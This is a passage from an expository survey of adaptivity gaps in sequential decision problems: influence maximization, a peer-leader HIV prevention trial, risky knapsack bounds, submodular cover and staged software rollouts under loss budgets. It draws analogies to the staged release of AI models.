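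Tong and Wang simulated the greedy plan on seven networks, with 5 or 50 starters and with waits of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 rounds or until the end, running each combination 500 times. Waiting until the end always reached the most people, but the length of the wait made little difference. With five starters on a network built from Twitter activity, even choosing everyone in advance gave the same final reach. With 50 starters, a wait of one round reached almost as many people as the longest wait, much sooner, so they suggest waiting one round (d = 1) where time matters.

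They also give a plausible reason for this. With the link probabilities they chose, a spread usually died out within eight rounds, and one round may already have shown most of it. The simulations therefore support short waits when most of the effect appears early, but provide little evidence about processes that look quiet for a long time before they grow.

### How far a problem is from the ideal

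Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure the departure from diminishing returns directly, without reference to waiting. They take a record ψ of what the planner has seen and any plan π that makes up to k further picks. Their adaptive submodularity ratio is

γ = min over ψ and π of [ Σ P(π picks e | ψ) × Δ(e | ψ) ] / Δ(π | ψ),

where the sum runs over all items e. The top line adds up what each item would be expected to gain if picked now, weighted by the chance that the plan gets round to it. The bottom line is what the whole plan gains on average. If returns diminish in expectation, a plan can't gain more than the top line, and γ is 1. A smaller γ means that some plan gains much more than its items seem to promise, because each result makes later picks more valuable. The adaptive greedy rule is then certain of a share of 1 − e^(−γ).

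Suppose a company has two advertisements for one customer. Exactly one would work, but the company doesn't know which, so each has an expected gain of 1/2. If the company shows the first, and the second only if the first fails, it always succeeds and gains 1. It shows the first every time and the second half the time. Weighting each expected gain by how often the advertisement is shown gives a numerator of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so γ is at most 3/4. With k advertisements, the bound is (k + 1)/(2k), which approaches 1/2 as k grows.

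Fujii and Sakaue prove that no two-layer network does worse than this, even in the triggering model, where a person's contacts need not act independently. The greedy guarantee on such networks is therefore above 39%. They also show that for the linear threshold model on two layers, the adaptivity gap is at most 2k/(k + 1), which is less than 2 for any number of starters.

That reassurance does not extend to networks with more layers. In one of the paper's examples, a message travels down a long line of people. Each person usually listens to the one before, but occasionally listens to a private contact outside the line instead. A planner who sees where the message stopped can restart it by picking the right outsider, but no particular outsider seems worth much in advance. For a line of 10,000 people with a 1% chance of a break at each step, the paper's formula puts γ at about 0.03 or less,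 even though the planner sees every result.

The greedy rule may still perform well when γ is low. In Golovin and Krause's row of three people under myopic feedback, γ is at most 0.01, which guarantees at most about 1% of the best reach. D'Angelo and colleagues' theorem guarantees 39% on the same network. For a planner with two starters, Tong and Wang's regret ratio there is 1, which guarantees 63%, because only one starter remains to be chosen and news about the last link can't change that choice. The three results measure different things, and a planner may use whichever guarantee is highest for their timetable and feedback.

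### When nobody knows how likely people are to pass a message on

All these guarantees assume that the planner knows the network and the probability on each link. In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) knew neither the network nor the probabilities. They wanted to recruit young people experiencing homelessness as peer leaders, to encourage others at their drop-in centre to use condoms and get tested for HIV. They assumed an independent cascade with the same probability p on every link, but had no data to estimate p.

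Robust influence maximization looks for starters who do reasonably well whatever the truth turns out to be. If f(S, p) is the expected reach of a set S of starters and OPT(p) is the best reach possible at that value of p, the aim is to find

max over S of min over p of f(S, p) / OPT(p),

where p ranges over every value that the planner considers plausible. Dividing by OPT(p) is important, as an invented example shows. Only two people are available to start a message. Eve has five contacts who know nobody else. Femi has one contact, who knows ten more people. The probability p is either 0.1 or 0.9.

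| Starter | Reach if p = 0.1 | Reach if p = 0.9 | Worst share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1.5 (best) | 5.5 | 55% |
| Femi | 1.2 | 10 (best) | 80% |

Eve would win if we compared people by their lowest reach. That always occurs at p = 0.1, so the high value of p would never affect the choice. Femi wins when we compare them by their worst share instead. She reaches 0.3 fewer people than Eve if p is low, but 4.5 more if it is high.

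Finding the best robust set is computationally hard, and in general no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best value. Wilder and colleagues therefore let their algorithm choose sets at random, with probabilities set so that the average share is high for each p. Picking Eve 31% of the time would raise the guaranteed average in the example from 80% to 86%. Their method guarantees about 40% of the best such average. In practice they drew several sets and kept the best one. Because they knew so little about p, they let it range over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

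Robust planning works without knowing p, while online methods try to learn it. In one online version, called a bandit problem, a planner repeatedly chooses starters, watches each spread and learns which choices work. The early rounds are partly experiments, and the planner accepts poor results in them to get better ones later. Wilder and colleagues rejected this approach because it can take tens or hundreds of rounds to produce good results. Methods that estimate the link probabilities typically need hundreds of spreads on the same network, which an advertiser on a social media site can collect. In Wilder and colleagues' trial, peer leaders had three months to spread the message. At that pace, a hundred rounds would take 25 years, and most young people leave a given centre within about six months.

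### Peer leaders for HIV prevention

CHANGE, the system that Wilder and colleagues built, first needed data on who knew whom. Facebook was little use, because some of the young people didn't have accounts and many others weren't connected there to the people they spent time with. Social workers had to ask them in person, which often took a week or more. CHANGE reduced this work by selecting only about 20% of participants to question. It picked half of these at random, then picked one random contact of each. The first half covered different parts of the network, and the contacts tended to be better connected, because people with many friends are on more people's lists.

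CHANGE also had to account for invited leaders who didn't attend, perhaps because they had been arrested or had no money for the bus. Based on pilot studies, its model gave each leader a 0.5 probability of attending, independently of the others, so one person's absence was not evidence about anyone else's. The team trained leaders in three or four small sessions, and after each one CHANGE recalculated whom to invite next, given who had attended so far. Attendance is known at once, and for any fixed p this problem is adaptive submodular. The plan adapted only to attendance, not to how far the message had spread.

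The trial enrolled 713 young people at three drop-in centres in a large US city over two years. In one of its three arms, CHANGE chose the leaders. In another, the team recruited the most popular young people as leaders, which is the standard method in public health. The third was an observation group without leaders. Each centre hosted each arm once, at least six months apart, making nine deployments with different participants. In the two arms with leaders, about 15% of participants received the half-day training.

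The main outcomes were two kinds of sex without a condom, which participants reported for the previous month. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds than in the observation group, after adjusting for demographics and earlier behaviour.

| Outcome | CHANGE: odds ratio (95% interval) | Most popular: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) |
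| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

Only the 31% reduction in the odds of anal sex without a condom was statistically significant at the 5% level. Most of the improvement in the CHANGE arm had appeared by the one-month survey, while the other leaders' groups took until the third month. An early effect matters at centres whose clients soon leave.

Wilder and colleagues' conclusion that CHANGE was substantially more effective than recruiting the most popular young people is stronger than the table supports. The table compares each method with the observation group, and the two methods' intervals overlap almost completely, so chance could explain the difference between them. Each arm had only three groups, and the team could not randomise individuals because the leaders' influence was supposed to spread through the whole centre. A third of participants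 missed the one-month survey, 42% missed the three-month survey and a quarter missed both, although those who missed them had not reported significantly different behaviour at the start.

However, the comparison favoured the standard method in one respect, because the team surveyed the full network to find the most popular young people. CHANGE used information from only a fifth of the participants and still did at least about as well, which is useful to any agency that can't afford a full survey.

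We can't tell from the trial how much adapting helped. CHANGE differed from the standard method in how it sampled the network and chose leaders, and no arm used CHANGE with an invitation list fixed in advance.

The team had earlier designed a more sophisticated, adaptive way to explore the network, in which each answer determined whom to question next. It had proven guarantees for some kinds of network, but they abandoned it because any one young person might be hard to find, and a single missing answer would delay all the questions after it.

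## The stochastic knapsack: what one look is worth when a mistake loses everything

Many planners, like Wilder and colleagues, can look at the results a few times, but not after every step. Recent work on the stochastic knapsack measures how much those few looks help when one mistake destroys everything gained so far.

### Two kinds of overflow

In Dean and colleagues' stochastic knapsack, each item has a known value and a random size, and an item that overflows the capacity of 1 loses only its own value. In the risky version, an overflow forfeits the value of every item in the knapsack. Barak and Talgam-Cohen compare this version to a drone that collects valuable samples on one battery charge. Each sample drains an unknown amount of energy, and if the battery runs out, the drone loses all its samples. Another name for the risky version is the blackjack knapsack, after the card game in which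 a player who goes over 21 loses the stake.

A release with a catastrophic threshold resembles the stochastic knapsack. Suppose each tranche of users brings a predictable benefit and an unpredictable amount of misuse. Defenders can cope with misuse up to some total, but beyond it a disaster cancels all the benefits. The knapsack planner knows the capacity and sees at each look exactly how much of it is left, while a real developer doesn't know where the threshold lies or how much misuse has already happened.

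When an overflow loses only the item that caused it, the planner has no reason to stop, so a fixed plan is an order of items. The order can matter a lot. If two items have size 2/3 and are worth 1 and 2, only the first one inserted will fit, so the planner should start with the one worth 2. In the risky version, a fixed plan must include a stopping point, and the order of the items before it makes no difference, because they are worth nothing unless they all fit.

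Dean and colleagues give an example of how much a planner loses by being unable to take an item back out. Suppose there are 100 items worth 1 each, and each is equally likely to take up no room or be slightly too big for the knapsack. On average, only one item goes in before an overflow ends the process. A planner who could remove the oversized items would fit about 50. Looking adds nothing here, because the planner learns that an item is too big only when it overflows the knapsack.

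### How far a fixed plan can fall behind

Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that the adaptivity gap of the risky version is between 2 and 8.47. Dean and colleagues had proved an upper bound of 9.5. *Adaptivity in the stochastic blackjack knapsack problem* (2014) gives an upper bound of 11.66 by a different method, and 8 for items whose sizes follow a Bernoulli (all-or-nothing) distribution. When only the overflowing item is lost, the gap is between 1.37 and 4.

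The plan behind the 8.47 involves no looking. The planner ranks the items by value per unit of expected size, counting any size above 1 as 1 and discounting the value of items that might not fit even alone. The planner then adds items in that order until their expected total size is half the capacity. A total that averages 1/2 can exceed 1 at most half the time, so the whole set fits with probability at least 1/2.

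To compare this with the best adaptive policy, let Φ be the value the planner could collect if every item took up its expected size and could be cut to fit. The half-full set is worth at least Φ/2 if it fits, so at least Φ/4 on average. No adaptive policy can average more than 2Φ, because the items it tries have a total size of at most 2, even including the one that overflows. The best adaptive policy therefore averages at most 8 times as much as the half-full set. Often no set has an expected size of exactly one half, so the planner takes the best of three nearby sets, which raises the bound to 2φ³, or about 8.47, where φ is the golden ratio.

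The lower bound of 2 comes from a long sequence of items, each worth 1. Each item is equally likely to turn out tiny or almost as big as the knapsack. Barak and Talgam-Cohen choose the sizes so that any number of tiny items leave room for one big one, but a big one leaves no room for anything after it. A planner who commits to one item gets 1 for certain. Two items are worth 2 but fit only half the time, and three are worth 3 but fit only a quarter of the time, so no fixed plan averages more than 1. A planner who checks each item's size after adding it can keep going until one is big. The average value is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which approaches 2.

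In the same row, each extra look adds half as much as the one before. A planner with k looks does best to use one after each of the first k items, which gives an average of 2 − 1/2^k. One look raises the average from 1 to 1.5, a second raises it to 1.75 and a third to 1.875.

### The most that one look can add

Barak and Talgam-Cohen call the benefit of a limited number of looks a semi-adaptivity gap. The 0–k gap compares the best plan with k looks to the best fixed plan. The k–n gap compares the best plan with a look after each of n items to the best plan with k looks. In the risky version, the 0–1 gap is exactly 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, so the best plan with one look can be worth up to about 69% more than the best fixed plan.

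A planner with one look puts in a first batch, checks the room left, and then adds a second batch or stops. Barak and Talgam-Cohen treat each batch as a single item, which leaves a first item and a choice of second items. In the worst case for a fixed plan, a more valuable second item is less likely to fit, by just enough to cancel out its extra value. The first item is worth 1 in the small example that follows.

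| Second item | Its value | Chance that it fits | Value of committing to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 3/4 | 4/3 × 3/4 = 1 |
| Large | 1 | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

The second items each take up more than half the knapsack, so they can't both go in, and every fixed plan is worth at most 1. A planner who checks the remaining room after putting in the first item adds the large one if it fits, which happens half the time, for a total of 2. In a quarter of cases only the medium one fits, and adding it gives a total of 4/3. In the remaining quarter the planner stops with 1. The planner's average total is 1.58.

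Adding more choices between these sizes raises the average further. Suppose that for every probability t between 1/2 and 1 there is a second item that fits with probability t and is worth 1/t − 1. Committing to any of them still gives 1, but one look now gives

1/2 × 2 + ∫ (1/t) dt from 1/2 to 1 = 1 + ln 2.

The range of t can't usefully go below 1/2. An item that fits less often than that would have to be worth more than 1, and a planner could then do better by committing to that item alone. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that no other instance is worse by turning any instance into one of this form through a series of changes that never lower the ratio.

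### What a few looks guarantee

A fully adaptive planner can outperform one who never looks by a factor of 2, and a single look improves the result by a factor of at most 1.69. So in some instances, a fully adaptive planner does at least 2/1.69, or about 1.18, times as well as a planner with one look. The known upper limit on that factor is 8.26, only slightly below the limit of 8.47 for a planner who never looks.

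The guarantees improve faster when every item is small compared with the knapsack. Barak and Talgam-Cohen's planner fills a fixed share of the remaining room, looks, then fills the same share of what is left. With k looks, the best share is 1/(k + 2), and the planner falls behind full adaptivity by a factor of at most 2 × ((k + 2)/(k + 1))^(k + 2), plus an error that vanishes as the items shrink.

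| Looks | Share of the remaining room to fill each time | Furthest behind the best adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 6.10 |
| Many | close to 0 | 5.44 |

The first look accounts for almost half of the total improvement. A planner who expects to look again also fills less of the knapsack at each step, which leaves room to use what they learn.

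If items are large, each taking up at least a fraction ε of the knapsack on average, the knapsack will almost certainly be full after about (1/ε) × log(1/ε) items, so later looks hardly matter. Combining this with the argument for small items shows that, for any mixture of items, the planner can get within a factor of about 6.44 + √ε of the best adaptive value, using a number of looks that depends on ε but not on the number of items. *A PTAS for a Class of Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2018) had guaranteed a factor of 8 with a policy that could look after every item. It also showed that if the capacity can be exceeded slightly, a fast algorithm can get as close as one likes to the best adaptive value, so part of the difficulty comes from the capacity being a hard limit.

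A factor of 6.44 guarantees the planner only about 16% of the best possible value, compared with 12% for the fixed plan. These are worst-case guarantees for particular methods, and nobody has found an instance where the best fixed plan gets less than about half.

### Many tiny items

Another of Barak and Talgam-Cohen's examples has an almost unlimited supply of identical items, each worth a tiny amount ε. An item fills the whole knapsack with probability ε and otherwise takes up no room. The first filling item fits, but the second causes an overflow. If an overflow loses only the last item, the planner should keep adding items. This gives an average value of nearly 2, and looking does not increase it.

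In the risky version, the planner has to stop somewhere. Suppose a fixed plan has x/ε items, which are worth x in total. When ε is very small, the chance that none of them fills the knapsack is e^(−x), and the chance that exactly one does is x × e^(−x). The plan is therefore worth

x × (1 + x) × e^(−x).

This is highest, at about 0.84, when x is the golden ratio (1.62). The plan loses everything 48% of the time.

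A planner who looks after every item takes no risk until the first filling item turns up. Let t be the value collected by then. From that point on, each further item adds ε but has a probability ε of destroying everything collected so far, so it is worth adding only while the total is below 1. If t is already 1 or more, the planner stops and keeps t. If t is below 1, the planner tries to get to 1, and succeeds with probability e^(−(1 − t)). Since t has probability density e^(−t), the expected value is

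∫ e^(−t) × e^(−(1 − t)) dt from 0 to 1, plus ∫ t × e^(−t) dt from 1 to ∞,

which is 1/e + 2/e = 3/e, or about 1.10. This is 1.31 times the value of the best fixed plan.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen's paper gives a higher adaptive value, 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37. Its proof multiplies ε by the number of items the policy plans to insert, so it also counts items in runs that overflow and earn nothing. For the same reason, the chance of an overflow is 1 − 2/e, or 26%, not the 37% in the paper. The paper's bounds on the gaps don't depend on this example.

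| Plan | Expected value | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | 0.84 | 48% |
| Best plan with one look | 0.92 | 43% |
| Look after every item and stop at the first filling one | 1.00 | 0% |
| Best plan with a look after every item | 1.10 | 26% |

The best time for a single look is after about 1.3/ε items. The planner stops if one has filled the knapsack and otherwise adds about 0.86/ε more. With this one look, the planner gains about a third of what constant looking would give.

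The third row matters most for a release with a catastrophic threshold. A planner who stops at the first warning gives up only 9% of the best possible value and removes the risk completely. The best plan carries a 26% chance of disaster because a disaster in this model only resets the planner's value to zero. A real catastrophe could do much more harm than the earlier benefits were worth.

If an overflow in the example also carries a penalty of 1, the adaptive planner should always stop at the first filling item and still gets 1.00, while the best fixed plan falls to 0.47. With a penalty of 10, the adaptive planner still gets 1.00, but the best fixed plan falls to 0.05. The ratio between them grows without limit as the penalty increases, so the 8.47 bound does not hold for disasters that do more than cancel past gains.

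This advantage depends entirely on the planner seeing a harmless warning in time. Suppose each item had a probability ε of being too big for the knapsack, so that the first bad item caused the overflow. Looking would then reveal nothing useful beforehand, and the best planner, with or without looks, would stop after 1/ε items and get 1/e, or about 0.37. In an AI release, the advantage would depend on whether serious misuse comes after visible near misses, which the knapsack results can't establish.

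### Reaching a target in a few rounds

The knapsack planner wants as much value as possible from limited room. Other planners must reach a fixed target at the lowest cost, like a developer who must rule out every failure on a list before widening access. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) studies such problems. The planner pays for each item, which then turns into one of several possible outcomes. A monotone submodular function f, with whole-number values, measures how much the outcomes so far have covered, and Q is its value when everything is covered. For a team that has to find 100 flaws, f is the number found so far and Q is 100.

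The adaptivity gap is now the expected cost of the best commitment divided by that of the best adaptive policy, and it can be large. Suppose a broad scan finds all but one of the 100 flaws, missing one at random. Each flaw also has its own test, which finds only that flaw, and the scan and each test cost 1. A team that looks at the scan's result can then run the one test it needs, for a total cost of 2. If the team has to fix the order in advance, it runs the scan and then works through the tests until it finds the last flaw, for an average total cost of 51.5. The ratio is about 26, and it grows in proportion to Q.

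When the aim was to collect as much value as possible with diminishing returns, the gap was at most 1.58. The difference arises because the teams here must reach the full target. After the scan, both teams have found 99% of the flaws. A planner paid per flaw would lose little by missing the last one, but the team with a fixed order has to find it and spends nearly all its money doing so.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a planner with r rounds starts each round by choosing an order for all the remaining items. The planner works down the list until f reaches a chosen level, then uses everything seen so far to choose a new order. With only one round, the planner commits to a single order at the start. Agarwal and colleagues show that with r rounds, the planner's cost is at most Q^(1/r) times that of the best adaptive policy, up to logarithmic factors. They also give instances in which every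 r-round plan costs at least Q^(1/r)/r³ times as much as the best adaptive policy, up to a constant factor.

Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, tightened the upper bound to Q^(1/r) × log Q, again up to a constant factor. Each of their rounds ends when the uncovered part of the target has shrunk by a factor of Q^(1/r), so the planner never follows an old order long enough for most of it to become useless. If Q is 10,000 and there are two rounds, the first ends when 100 units remain.

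If Q is a million, Q^(1/r) falls from a million with one round to 1,000 with two, 100 with three and 10 with six, so the second round makes far more difference than any later one. The lower bound weakens quickly because it is divided by r³. It is about 125 for two rounds and 4 for three, and from four rounds on it proves no loss. With about log Q rounds, the cost is within a factor of about log Q of the best adaptive policy's cost. That is the best factor any fast algorithm can guarantee under standard assumptions, however many rounds it uses.

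These bounds assume that the items are independent. Ghuge and colleagues also allow outcomes to depend on a common hidden truth, as when every test is of the same patient or every tranche of users has the same model. The factor is then about s^(1/r), up to logarithmic factors, where s is the number of possible scenarios. A doctor who has to distinguish 1,000 possible conditions may need several rounds of tests. With only two conditions, s^(1/r) is never more than 2, so extra rounds can't change this factor much. By analogy, the number of looks a developer needs would depend on how many different ways the model could be harmful, not on how many people use it.

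Ghuge and colleagues tested their methods on covering problems with about 1,200 items, built from real data, and on diagnosis problems with about 400 real or 10,000 artificial scenarios. Costs fell sharply as the first few rounds were added, and with six or seven rounds they were nearly as low as with full adaptivity.

Within each of these rounds, the planner watches the total and can stop partway down the list, but in a staged release, a developer who opens access to a whole tranche at once commits to the entire group. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if each round is a fixed set and the planner must be certain of reaching the target, the last round has to include every remaining item. The bounds hold only if the planner accepts a small chance of falling short. In Ghuge and colleagues' version for a few rounds, accepting a failure probability of η multiplies the cost guarantee by r/η,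 where r is the number of rounds. With three rounds and a 5% chance of failure, that is a factor of 60.

### When early choices close off later ones

Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, describe a problem in which commitment does far worse even though the planner only wants to collect value. In stochastic probing, each of n elements has an independent random value that the planner can see only by probing the element. One rule limits which sets of elements the planner may probe, and another limits which sets of probed elements the planner may keep. Both rules can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as every subset of a permitted set is also permitted.

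The construction is a tree with many branches at each junction. The planner may probe one path from the root and all the branches that leave it, but may keep only the elements along a single path. Suppose each junction has 100 branches, each with a 2% chance of being valuable. An adaptive planner probes all 100, finds at least one valuable branch 87% of the time, and follows it to the next junction. A planner who commits must choose the whole path in advance, and each branch along it has only a 2% chance of being valuable. Other branches the planner probes may be valuable, but they lead away from almost everything else the planner has probed.

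A full tree of this kind would need a huge number of elements, so Rubinstein and Singla use the same elements in many places. They borrow an idea from error-correcting codes so that different paths overlap very little. They also stack layers of trees, with the most valuable elements nearest the root. The resulting adaptivity gap for n elements is of order (log n / log log n)², which grows without limit as n increases. Earlier work had bounded the gap at roughly log² n, so this is close to the worst possible case.

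The gap is this large only because both rules are so general. If the final value has diminishing returns instead of depending on a complicated rule about what to keep, the gap is at most 2, even with very general limits on what the planner may probe. Committing in advance loses so much in the tree because each choice determines which later choices are still available. A developer who can open tranches in any order doesn't face this problem, but a developer might face it if working with the first partners ruled out others later.

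Rubinstein and Singla conclude from their results that it is generally better to settle high-stakes decisions early and leave smaller ones until later. Staged releases usually do the opposite and begin with a small group. The two are consistent because the principle comes from stochastic probing, where no element has a negative value. A bad probe can at worst use up an opportunity, so a planner loses nothing by starting where the most is at stake.

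## Software updates released in phases under a loss budget

Software companies also usually release an update to a small share of users first, because it can crash phones or lose orders. They widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call this a phased release or staged rollout. It is the closest established practice to the staged release of an AI model, and statisticians have worked out rules for how large each step should be.

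### Fixed schedules and schedules that respond to results

Apple lets app developers release an update on a fixed seven-day schedule. The update reaches 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and finally 100% of users with automatic updates on successive days, according to Apple's *Release a version update in phases*. The early users are a random sample. Developers can pause the release for up to 30 days in total. A developer who would pause after a burst of crash reports is following an adaptive policy, while one who never checks has committed to the schedule in advance. Any user can still download the update manually.

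Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* explains that developers on its app store choose what percentage of users receive an update at each stage, and that the percentage never rises automatically. Halting a rollout stops the update from reaching more people, but those who already have it keep it.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage in December 2025 that shows what can happen when a change isn't released in stages. Engineers were gradually rolling out a security change when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They switched the tool off through a different system, which sent the instruction to the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and sites accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). In 2026 Cloudflare finished extending gradual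 release to most such changes, with automatic reversal if monitoring finds a fault. On one of its systems, free customers get each change first, which protects paying customers but means that the early users aren't a random sample of all customers.

### The cost of going slowly

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year by 2018, and a typical one took four steps of about six days each to reach all users. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, argue that much of this caution was wasted. If a share q of users gets the update and the rest keep the old version as a control group, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). The variance is more than five times as high when 5% of users get the update as when 50% do.

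According to Xu and colleagues, a two-day test on 50% of users would detect an update that lowers revenue by 1%, but a two-week test on 10% would not. The slower test also results in 40% more user-days on the worse version. Xu and colleagues recommend moving to 50% as soon as the risk looks small, then staying there for at least a week to measure the effect precisely.

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) at Uber compared fixed release schedules with two that respond to results. The power-based rule chooses a group large enough to detect a harm of a given size. The risk-based rule chooses the largest group for which the probability of losing more than a set amount stays below 10%. They tested the rules on data from a real release, adding an artificial change of about 5% to represent a harmful update, and ran each version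 200 times.

| Schedule | Hours to detect a harmful update | Hours to release a harmless one fully | Average loss from a harmful update | Harmful runs over the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1, 5, 20, 50% | 58 | 67 | 135 | 12% |
| Fixed: 1, 10, 20, 50% | 52 | 63 | 141 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 124 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 127 | 12% |

The risk-based rule broke the loss limit as often as the slower fixed schedule, but released a harmless update 15 hours sooner. All four schedules used the same hourly test and withdrew the update when the test detected harm, so the table shows only the added effect of adapting the pace of release when the decision to stop is already adaptive.

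### From a loss budget to a group size

Zhao and colleagues allow a 10% risk at every stage, so the total risk can exceed 10%. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) instead limit the risk of the whole release. The developer sets a loss budget B and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable probability of losing more than B. A user's loss is the outcome they would have had with the old version minus their outcome with the new one. Nobody can observe both, so the algorithm estimates the loss by comparing users who get the new version with randomly chosen users who keep the old one.

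The developer then divides δ among the stages. If stage t gets a share Δ_t, the shares must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ,

because the release stays within budget only if it gets through every stage. With a tolerance of 5% and ten equal shares, each stage may carry a risk of 0.51%. A developer who doesn't know how many stages there will be can use shares that shrink fast enough to go on forever. One such series begins with 3.1%, 0.8% and 0.3%.

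Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of the average outcome under each version. The estimate starts as a normal distribution with a chosen mean and variance σ₀². After M users whose individual outcomes have variance σ², the variance of the estimate falls to 1/(1/σ₀² + M/σ²), and its mean moves towards the observed average.

The algorithm then looks for the largest group size m that satisfies the central inequality. With losses written as positive numbers, this is

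P(total loss after stage t > B | results so far) ≤ Δ_t.

If the total loss has an expected value of μ(m) and a standard deviation of σ(m), the same condition is

(B − μ(m)) / σ(m) ≥ z_t,

where z_t is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability Δ_t. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in m, so the algorithm needs no simulation. It never gives the update to more than half of a stage's users, and the final step from half to everyone lies outside the method.

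For an example, take a budget of 500, a tolerance of 5% and the settings that Li and colleagues use in their simulations. There are ten stages of 500 users, individual outcomes have a variance of 10, and the starting estimate for each version has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. In the first stage the expected loss is 0, and

σ(m)² = 200m² + 20m.

The first term comes from the unknown average effect, which all users share, and the second from individual luck. A share of 0.51% makes z equal to 2.57. With 13 users, 500/σ(m) is 2.71, which is high enough. With 14 it is 2.52, which is below 2.57, so the algorithm gives the update to 13 of the 500 users. The size of the second group depends on their results.

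| Average effect per user in stage 1 | Users who get the update in stage 2 |
|---|---|
| +1 | 250 (the maximum) |
| 0 | 206 |
| −1 | 139 |

Even when the update appears to lose 1 per user, the algorithm gives it to over ten times as many people as before. It picks the largest group the budget allows, whether or not the update seems worth releasing. If later results also showed a loss of 1 per user, the next two stages would add 139 and 35 users, and the release would have used 326 of its loss budget of 500. A developer who uses this method therefore needs a separate rule for withdrawing an update that looks harmful.

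### Simulated releases

Li and colleagues simulated three kinds of update 500 times each. One improved outcomes by 1 per user and another worsened them by 1. The third began with a loss of 2 per user and improved by 0.5 at each stage until it reached a gain of 2, as might happen if engineers fixed it during the release. Larger budgets and tolerances usually led to faster releases. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the initially harmful update sometimes never reached half the users.

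The update spread faster when the developer made only 400 of the 500 in the loss budget available during the first five stages, or saved most of the tolerance for the last five. Early users then used up less of the budget while the update was still bad. A planner filling a knapsack who expects to look again before finishing leaves room for a similar reason.

Li and colleagues also compared their algorithm with a form of Thompson sampling, a method from clinical trials that favours whichever treatment currently looks better. If p is the estimated probability that the new version is better, each user gets it with probability p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c), where c is a tuning parameter. In the simulations, a small c made the release start too fast and a large c made it too slow. The method also does not take the budget into account.

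This comparison disadvantages Thompson sampling. To make it start cautiously, Li and colleagues gave it a prior centered on a loss of 2 per user from the update, as strong as data from 200 users in each group. This makes p about one in eight billion, so by the formula the first group is about 9% of users if c is 0.1 and 1% if c is 0.2. Thompson sampling also has a different aim, since it doesn't have to stay within a loss limit.

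For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn. They had no access to individual records for privacy reasons, so they simulated users from each stage's averages and variances and cut the number of users 10,000-fold. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a stated budget, but it roughly matched the algorithm's schedule for a tolerance of 1% and a budget of 1,500, of which only 400 was available in the early stages. Li and colleagues suggest that similar comparisons could reveal the risk limits implicit in past releases. But the average outcome was usually near 0.38, and the update changed it by at most 0.0011, so the reconstruction tests the pace of a nearly neutral release and provides little evidence about catching a bad one.

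The LinkedIn figures also point to a weakness in how the algorithm pools its data. Between the third and fourth stages, the average outcome with the old version fell by 38%. The algorithm compares all users who have had the update so far with all who have not. If the share with the update has grown, more of that group comes from recent stages, so a general change over time can look like an effect of the update.

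Suppose an update with no effect goes to 10 of 500 users at a stage when the average outcome is 0, and to 250 of 500 at another stage when it is 1. The pooled averages are 0.96 with the update and 0.34 without it, an apparent gain of 0.62. An update that caused a real loss of 0.5 per user could therefore still look beneficial. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing equal numbers of users with and without the update at every stage and leaving everyone else out.

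To check the risk limit, Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of five kinds of update. For four of them, including one with many extreme outcomes, the loss exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs, compared with a tolerance of 5%. The paper lists the basic case as a gain of 1 per user, but an update that good could hardly ever lose 500. Two of the other cases have a loss of 1 per user, so the 1.2% almost certainly describes harmful updates. The rate is below 5% because the limit is exact only if every stage uses its full share of the risk and no stage recovers earlier losses.

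### What a commitment could do with the same budget

Li and colleagues' method controls a risk, but it assigns no value to reaching users sooner and does not search for the best fixed plan, so it gives no adaptivity gap. One can still ask how many people a fixed plan could reach under the same limit.

In the example with a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%, a developer who had to choose every group size in advance could give the update to only 21 users over the whole release. With 22, the probability of losing more than 500 would be above 5%. The adaptive developer starts with 13 users. If the results keep matching a gain of 1 per user, each of the other nine stages adds 250 users, for a total of 2,263.

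Much of this contrast comes from the vague starting estimate, under which an average effect of 14 per user in either direction would be unremarkable. With a starting variance of 1 instead of 100, the fixed plan could reach 210 users and the adaptive one 2,382. These are user counts after good early results, not expected values, so their ratio can't be compared with the gaps for networks and knapsacks. They still show that a strict limit on losses can make early evidence very valuable, because a developer who can't adjust the release has to plan for the worst effect that still seems possible.

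### Tests that allow checking at any time

A developer who watches a rollout hour by hour can't rely on an ordinary significance test. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once, on a number of users fixed in advance. But a developer who keeps checking is certain to see a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

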